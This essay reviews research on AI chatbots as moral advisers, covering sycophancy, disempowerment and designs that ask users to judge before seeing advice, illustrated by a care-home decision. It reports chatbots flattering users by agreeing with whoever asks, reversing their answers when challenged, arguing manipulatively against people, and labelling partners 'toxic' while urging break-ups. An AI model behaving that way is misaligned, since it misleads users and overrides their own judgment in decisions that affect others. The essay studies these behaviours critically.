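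The chatbot's behaviour also affects what people ask it. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed a three-week study in which 1,015 people talked to an AI that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle use made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming AI, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one. Making a chatbot argue back may therefore not be enough on its own to make people rely on their own judgment.

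Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for more serious cases in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They had a Claude model rate each relevant conversation for "disempowerment potential", which includes the risk that the AI's moral judgments replace the user's own. That risk was rated severe in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

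In the worst cases, over dozens or hundreds of exchanges, the AI labelled people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Users nearly always sought these verdicts, asking questions like "am I wrong", and rarely pushed back. The ratings measure only potential effects, because the researchers could see what people typed but not what they valued or what they did afterwards.

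Users tended to like these exchanges. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations with signs that a user had already acted against their own values, or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, got a thumbs-up much less often. But the researchers often identified these conversations by the user's expressions of regret, so we would expect low ratings.

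### What developers say their chatbots should do

In an August 2025 post called *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that if someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should not give an answer but should help the person think by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI promised that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would follow soon. Under its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, a model may acknowledge or ask about a stance that a user includes in a question, but should not change its own position just to agree.

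Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes two aims that can conflict. Claude should encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. But the constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a failure of honesty. A daughter who asks Claude for its honest opinion about her father therefore has some claim to one.

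Chatbots don't clearly behave in line with these aims. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues had models guess whether a user wanted to get a fast answer, to learn, or to work the matter out alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet chose "fast answer" 49% to 58% of the time, while four smaller open models chose it at most 8% of the time. The test used questions that had previously drawn verdict-like replies, and few of them may have been as serious as a break-up. The models may also behave differently in the finished apps.

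### Private views, sealed answers and lists of considerations

The simplest remedy is to hide the user's first judgment from the chatbot. The interface would store the daughter's mark and pass on only her account of the situation. Experiments with pre-written advice already do this in effect, but none of those described so far randomly varied whether the adviser saw the first judgment, so we can't tell from them how much hiding it helps. It would at least deny a manipulative chatbot the information that the chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment used to argue against people.

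In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found another reason for keeping views private. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a trip, with an AI assistant that made mistakes in two of three answers. Half the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. These participants were more satisfied than the other half, spent less time checking the replies and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the decision that the questions had covered. For example, an assistant might respect someone's wish to have a professional install the lock but break the requirement to install it within a week.

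The assistant tailored its replies to these preferences, so people may have relaxed because they felt understood or because the answer suited them better. The decisions weren't moral ones, and the questions were meant to elicit preferences rather than reflection. Still, the result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's plan to have ChatGPT ask questions before it helps with a decision.

The daughter can reveal her view in how she tells the story, so it is hard to keep private in a chat. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-form results suggest that telling the story from her own side may be enough to win support. Software could first rewrite her account in neutral third-person language. In their study, this changed 27% of verdicts and moved blame away from single parties towards everyone or no one. The study couldn't settle whether those verdicts were better, because that is a moral question. A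 chatbot also needs to know what she cares about to give useful advice, and that is hard to separate from what she has concluded.

A second remedy is to have the model answer before it sees the user's view. The daughter would describe the situation, the model would write its advice, and the interface would hide that advice until she had recorded her mark. Designers could also measure sycophancy in each conversation by calculating the weight of advice for the model, as the share of the distance it moves towards the user's view. Suppose the hidden advice is 70 and her mark is 30. If the model's advice falls to 40 once it has read her view, it has moved 30 of the 40 points towards her, a weight of 0.75.

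None of these studies tested a sealed answer. The closest evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who asked models to explain their reasoning either before or after giving a verdict. On unaltered posts, 22.8% of verdicts differed between the two orders, so the order of steps matters to a model, but the user's view was not one of the steps. A model might also abandon its sealed answer during the conversation, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite benchmarks in which models reverse their answers when users challenge them. The interface would therefore have to keep the original advice on the screen as the conversation continued.

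The third remedy, giving considerations without a verdict, has been tested the most. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models consistently gave fewer verdict-like replies when told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. Extra training that taught four open models to prefer the less verdict-like of two replies worked about as well. Automatic quality scores fell as verdicts became less common.

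The researchers also asked 200 people to compare the two kinds of reply. People preferred the verdict-like replies overall, but chose the other kind when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The researchers did not test what people then decided. BIT's reflective chatbot comes closer to such a test, though more people dropped out.

A list of considerations can favour the user's view even if it gives no verdict. If the daughter's message mentions only the neighbours, the chatbot might list five reasons for her father to stay and one for him to move. Researchers could check for this by sending the same facts once from the daughter and once from her brother, then comparing the two lists.

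## Whether the results carry over to moral questions

Nobody can count wrong suggestions on a moral question, so making the daughter think first needs a justification other than reducing overreliance. She might benefit from understanding why her father should stay or move, whichever answer she reaches. Philosophers disagree about how valuable that understanding is, and psychologists disagree about whether thinking first would produce it or only make her stick to her first reaction. The experiments give little support for a pause alone and rather more for showing people arguments against the usual answer.

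### What deference leaves out

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but holds that she lacks moral understanding, which Hills treats as the abilities to follow an explanation, give it in your own words, and work out the answer to a similar case. People with these abilities can justify themselves to those they affect and do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

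By this standard, a forcing design could be worth having even if it never changed anyone's verdict. A daughter who can say why her father should stay is better able to decide again after he falls a third time. But the standard is hard to meet, because moving a slider to 30 exercises none of Hills's abilities and writing down a reason exercises only one or two. Hills also doesn't object to advice that people use in their own thinking, so on this view what the daughter does after reading the chatbot's reply matters as much as what she does before.

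In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), Sarah McGrath asks why it seems odd to defer to others on a purely moral question but not on most other matters. A question is purely moral in this sense if it remains open once a person knows all the other relevant facts. In a 2011 paper on moral expertise, McGrath adds that we can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather but have no independent check on a moral adviser.

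If so, the daughter can judge the chatbot mainly by comparing its answers with her own. A judge-first design gives her an answer of her own to compare, provided the chatbot answered without seeing it.

The word "purely" also matters here because the daughter's question is partly factual and partly moral. How likely her father is to fall again and what a care home costs are factual questions, and even a critic of moral deference would let her trust an expert on them. How much his wish to stay should count against his safety and her exhaustion is a moral question. An interface could answer the factual questions immediately and ask for her own judgment first only on the moral one. This proposal is an inference from the philosophy, since none of the experiments split a question in this way.

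### Two defences of relying on others

Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) starts from the fact that people often ask friends what they ought to do, and nobody thinks worse of them for it. When deference does look bad, Sliwa blames another feature of the case, such as that any decent adult should already have known the answer. Asking can also be sensible when your own judgment is likely to be biased. The daughter may favor the move because she is worn out and would benefit from it, or she may feel so guilty about benefiting that she leans too far against it.

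If Sliwa is right, the main reason to use a forcing design would be to get better answers. A design that makes people reject good advice, as happened when radiologists read the X-ray first, would then be much harder to justify.

David Enoch goes further in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He imagines someone who knows he is too ready to think wars justified and has a friend with better judgment on the subject. Enoch argues that this person should defer to the friend, because relying on his own judgment would expose other people to a greater risk of being wronged. Enoch accepts that moral understanding is valuable, but not that it justifies making others bear that risk. In the care home case, a mistake would mostly harm the father. If the chatbot's judgment were better than the daughter's, a design that made her stick to her own view could harm him.

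That argument works only if there is reason to believe that the adviser is more reliable, and a chatbot that tells both sides of a family quarrel they are right gives no such reason. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even people who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. This distrust doesn't show that the AI is unreliable, and it may not protect people from bad advice, since participants in the 12-country study also trusted AI less and still moved towards its advice.

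For today's chatbots, Hills and Enoch both give reasons to make the daughter check what she reads, Hills for the sake of her understanding and Enoch for her father's sake. If a chatbot were somehow shown to be a better judge than its users, Hills would still have a reason to keep the forcing step, but Enoch would have a reason to remove it.

### Whether a recorded verdict hardens

The main psychological objection to judge-first designs comes from Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), which argues that most moral judgments are quick intuitions and that people usually reason afterwards to defend them. If so, asking the daughter for a verdict elicits her intuition, and asking for her reasons prompts her to defend it before she sees the advice. Haidt did think that people sometimes reason their way out of a weak intuition, but he expected other people's arguments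 to change minds more often than private reflection does.

Some evidence fits the objection. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) summarises a series of studies in which people answered a moral dilemma and then evaluated reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both. They rarely changed their decisions, whichever reasons they read. But everyone had decided before reading the reasons, so the studies can't show whether the reasons would have had more influence if people had read them first. In a study by Tamura and colleagues, about a third of people reversed their answer after hearing ChatGPT's case against it, so people can at least sometimes change a verdict they have recorded.

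Corral and Rutchick (2023) came closer to testing whether people stop listening once they have had time to settle on an answer. In one experiment, 1,001 people read either the switch or the footbridge dilemma and rated how permissible the sacrifice was. Some rated it immediately and some after a two-minute wait. Others, either immediately or after the same wait, first read nine arguments against the usual answer (to approve of switching and disapprove of pushing) and ticked those they were considering.

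In the switch dilemma, the arguments moved people away from the usual answer whether or not they had waited beforehand. If two minutes of private justification had hardened their views, the arguments should have had little effect after the wait. Waiting without reading any arguments changed nothing, which counts against delayed designs. In the footbridge dilemma, where people's reactions are stronger, the arguments made no reliable difference in this experiment and made one in only one of the two earlier experiments. Resistance to argument may therefore depend more on how strongly people feel than on how long they have had to settle on a view. The experiment doesn't fully answer the objection, because participants didn't record a verdict before reading the arguments and waited only two minutes.

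The two earlier experiments, with about 800 people each, also included arguments for the usual answer, and these had no effect. Corral and Rutchick suggest that people already come up with such arguments themselves. People who saw four arguments on each side ticked more of those for the usual answer (about 2.1, against 1.6 for the other). A box that asks the daughter for the best reason on the other side would therefore probably add more than one that asks why she is right, which would mostly collect what she already had in mind.

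### Whether time helps people tell good arguments from bad

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) responded more hopefully to Haidt in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*. Their participants read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, followed by an argument that it was morally acceptable. Some read a strong argument, that our disgust at incest evolved because of the risk of birth defects and the couple had used contraception. Others read a weak one, that incest puts more love into the world. Some rated the behaviour immediately and others after time to reflect. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only when they had time to reflect.

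Designers of forcing steps would like this to be true, because it would mean that time makes people more discerning and not just more or less easy to persuade. The effect has not held up. In two preregistered replications with students in the Czech Republic, Herec, Sýkora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, tested 347 and then 717 people, although the original sample was only 142. The averages from the first replication, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), come from the team's Czech-language report, *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*:

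| Average rating | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated immediately | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Rated after two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

The extra time did not widen the gap in persuasiveness between the strong and weak arguments. In the larger replication, the strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but the difference was very small, and extra time again did not affect it.

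Incest may be a poor subject for this test. In the first replication, 35% of the students gave the lowest possible rating and another 30% the next lowest, so a bad argument could hardly lower their ratings. Herec and colleagues report that their students found the behaviour much less acceptable than the original participants did, and suggest that the students may have been less liberal. Time to reflect might still help people who are less certain, but nobody has shown that it does.

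Paxton and colleagues also found that people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas if they had just completed a short test of reflective thinking. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, a page in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists two failures to replicate the paper, at least one of which concerned this result.

Experiments on real controversies have had similar results. In the Cognitive Science Society's *Consequences and Convictions*, the moral psychologist Carme Isern-Mas describes two experiments in which people gave their views on seven bioethical questions, such as whether abortion should be permissible. A week later, they answered a question about the consequences of one of the practices (for abortion, when a fetus becomes able to feel pain) and gave their views on all seven questions again. In the first experiment, this brief reflection seemed to move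 people towards more progressive views. In the second, larger experiment, they moved equally in both directions.

Oktar and co-authors, writing in the journal *Cognition*, reply that moral deliberation has not had a fair test, because studies have used minimal interventions, short periods and artificial cases such as trolley problems. That is a reasonable complaint, but a two-minute form is also a minimal intervention over a short period. If only long and effortful deliberation changes moral views, most forcing designs won't change them. The evidence that reasoning changes minds is also weaker than its supporters claim. The philosophers Kumar and Campbell write that there is plenty of evidence that people change their moral opinions when they reason about consistency, but *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* points out that they cite only three papers, all about how the order of dilemmas affects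 people's answers.

The timing of the pause may also matter. A delayed design makes users wait before they see the advice, when they have nothing new to think about, whereas the 2012 experiment gave people the extra time after the argument. In Corral and Rutchick's switch dilemma, people who waited two minutes after reading the arguments moved slightly further than those who answered immediately (an average rating of 3.9 against 4.4 out of 7), a difference that was only just significant. This is weak evidence for putting the pause after the advice, though there is even less evidence for putting it before.

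### Recording reasons or values

If a bare verdict captures little, an interface could ask the user for reasons instead, though asking for reasons can change the answer. Ng and colleagues had people judge 48 dilemmas, made from 12 stories in four versions each. The versions varied in whether an action did more good than harm, and in whether a moral norm forbade or required it. This let the researchers separate concern for consequences from concern for norms, which the trolley problem mixes together. Some participants followed their gut feeling, while others thought about reasons that would justify their answers. In the first experiment, the second group also expected to have to explain some of their answers at the end.

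In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons followed moral norms more closely, and the time they took didn't explain the difference. In the third, thinking about reasons also had a larger effect than thinking about intuitions. Concern for consequences did not change reliably. A reasons box may therefore push the daughter towards whichever rule is easiest to state, such as that children should respect a parent's wishes, or that nobody should leave a frail man alone. Whether this improves her judgment is a moral question, but designers should know that asking for reasons can change what she decides.

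Recording values has a different problem. Giubilini and Savulescu have proposed an artificial moral adviser that works out what follows from the principles its users declare. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that people don't have a fixed set of values to enter into a machine, because they work out what matters to them in each situation and the answer changes with experience and context. Liu and colleagues also worry that people lose practice in moral judgment if they only accept or reject recommendations. If the objection is right, an interface should ask the daughter what matters to her in this decision, and let her change the list as she learns more, instead of giving her a general questionnaire.

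The best-known attempt to separate values from verdicts seems to show that people want an adviser who shares their values but disagrees with them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the US and the UK complete a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the choice was between going to a close friend's birthday party and staying at home to prepare a presentation. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the three advisers replied as follows:

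| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares values and decision | Go to the party | Being there shows you care | 31% |
| Shares decision only | Go to the party | It helps your reputation | 29% |
| Shares values only | Stay at home | Caring also means not overstretching yourself | 40% |

When asked which adviser they would want to consult about a similar decision of their own, participants chose the one that shared only their values significantly more often than either of the others. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view that starts from what they care about. That would be encouraging for anyone building a chatbot to disagree with its users.

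The evidence is indirect, though, because participants never said what they would do themselves. The researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, and they acknowledge that people's real decisions may differ. Two of the three advisers also recommended the same option, and this alone could produce the result even if nobody wanted to hear a different view. Suppose the questionnaire predicts people's preferences correctly 60% of the time, and everyone picks an adviser who agrees with them, choosing at random when two do. Then 30% of people would choose each of the two advisers recommending the predicted option and 40% would choose the third, almost exactly the published figures.

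This explanation also fits the finding that the first two advisers did equally well. If people were drawn to shared values, the adviser with the right decision and the right reasons should have done better than the one that talked about reputation. Researchers could find out which explanation is right by recording each person's own verdict before showing the replies.

Even then, the study measured which adviser people would choose, not whether the adviser changed their judgment or helped them understand the question. The preference also disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the replies. The share who wanted no adviser at all rose from 12% when the adviser would only be consulted to 38% when it would act for them.

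### Measures that need no answer key

In place of overreliance, researchers could measure whether people respond more to good reasons than to bad ones. To do this, they would randomise both the direction of the advice and the quality of its reasons, and calculate how strongly each kind of reason pulls on people's final answers:

pull = average answer after advice for the move − average answer after advice against it

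sensitivity to reasons = pull of good reasons − pull of bad reasons

These measures use only final answers, so they work for advice-first designs too. The figures below are invented to show why both are needed:

| On a 100-point scale | Pull of good reasons | Pull of bad reasons | Sensitivity to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first design | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Design that makes people stubborn | 16 | 10 | 6 |
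| Design that makes people discerning | 27 | 10 | 17 |

The last two designs would look equally good if we measured only how much bad reasons sway people, but one of them just makes people more stubborn, so they listen less to good reasons too.

Researchers can identify bad reasons without first deciding who is right about the care home. A reason is bad on either side if it gets the facts of the case wrong, is irrelevant to the question, or applies too broadly, such as one that would justify moving every pensioner. Good reasons could be those that people on both sides accept as relevant. The bad reasons must also be plausible, because absurd ones, like those about the feelings of laptops in Landes and colleagues' third study, are easy to spot.

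Averages can also hide movement when people shift in opposite directions, as they did in Isern-Mas's second experiment. Researchers should therefore also report how far people moved in either direction, minus how far they moved on questions where they received no advice. Isern-Mas's six other controversies are a model for that comparison.

If good and bad arguments differ in their effects as little as they did in the Czech study, a study would need about 3,100 people per group, or more than 12,000 in total, to detect a design that doubled the difference. Using questions on which opinion is less one-sided, and arguments that differ more in quality, would reduce that number.

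### Four versions of the daughter

No experiment has compared forcing designs on a moral question for different kinds of user, so what follows is inferred from the studies of other tasks and the experiments on moral judgment. The best design seems to depend less on personality traits such as need for cognition than on the daughter's state when she asks.

If she is undecided and is asked for a verdict first, she will mark 50, or another number for no good reason. The Amazon experiment suggests that recording a number before she has looked into the question gives little protection. She would do better to see the main considerations on both sides without a recommendation, then record a view, and get the chatbot's verdict only if she still wants it. A list of considerations may satisfy her less than an answer would, since people preferred verdict-like replies overall when Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues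 compared the two.

A daughter who has thought for a week and is sure that he should stay is the best candidate for a judge-first design, because she can record her view and her reason in a minute. The interface should hide both from the chatbot until the chatbot has written its advice. Her main risk is dismissing good advice, so the interface could ask what would change her mind, then show her the strongest case against her view and give her time to think about it. The footbridge results suggest that this will often fail when people have strong feelings. She may also not ask for advice at all. In an exploratory analysis, Park and colleagues found that the third of participants with the strongest value priorities declined to consult any adviser 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest.

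If she writes in distress at two in the morning, after his third fall, requiring her to judge first looks like a mistake. A required message drove many people out of BIT's survey, and a distressed user may leave for a chatbot that answers. A request to justify her view may also sound like an accusation. The software should deal with the practical questions immediately, such as whether someone is with him and whether he needs a doctor. It can hold back its verdict on the care home and tell her that she does not have to decide tonight.

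The last daughter has little time, because the hospital wants to discharge her father at five o'clock and needs to know where he is going. An advice-first design fits her best, as it did the hurried essay writers in Zhi and colleagues' experiment. The AI should give its recommendation and the best reason against it in one message, because she may not read a second. It should also ask whether the decision can be undone. If the home offers a two-week trial stay, she can give the hospital an answer by five and think it over afterwards.
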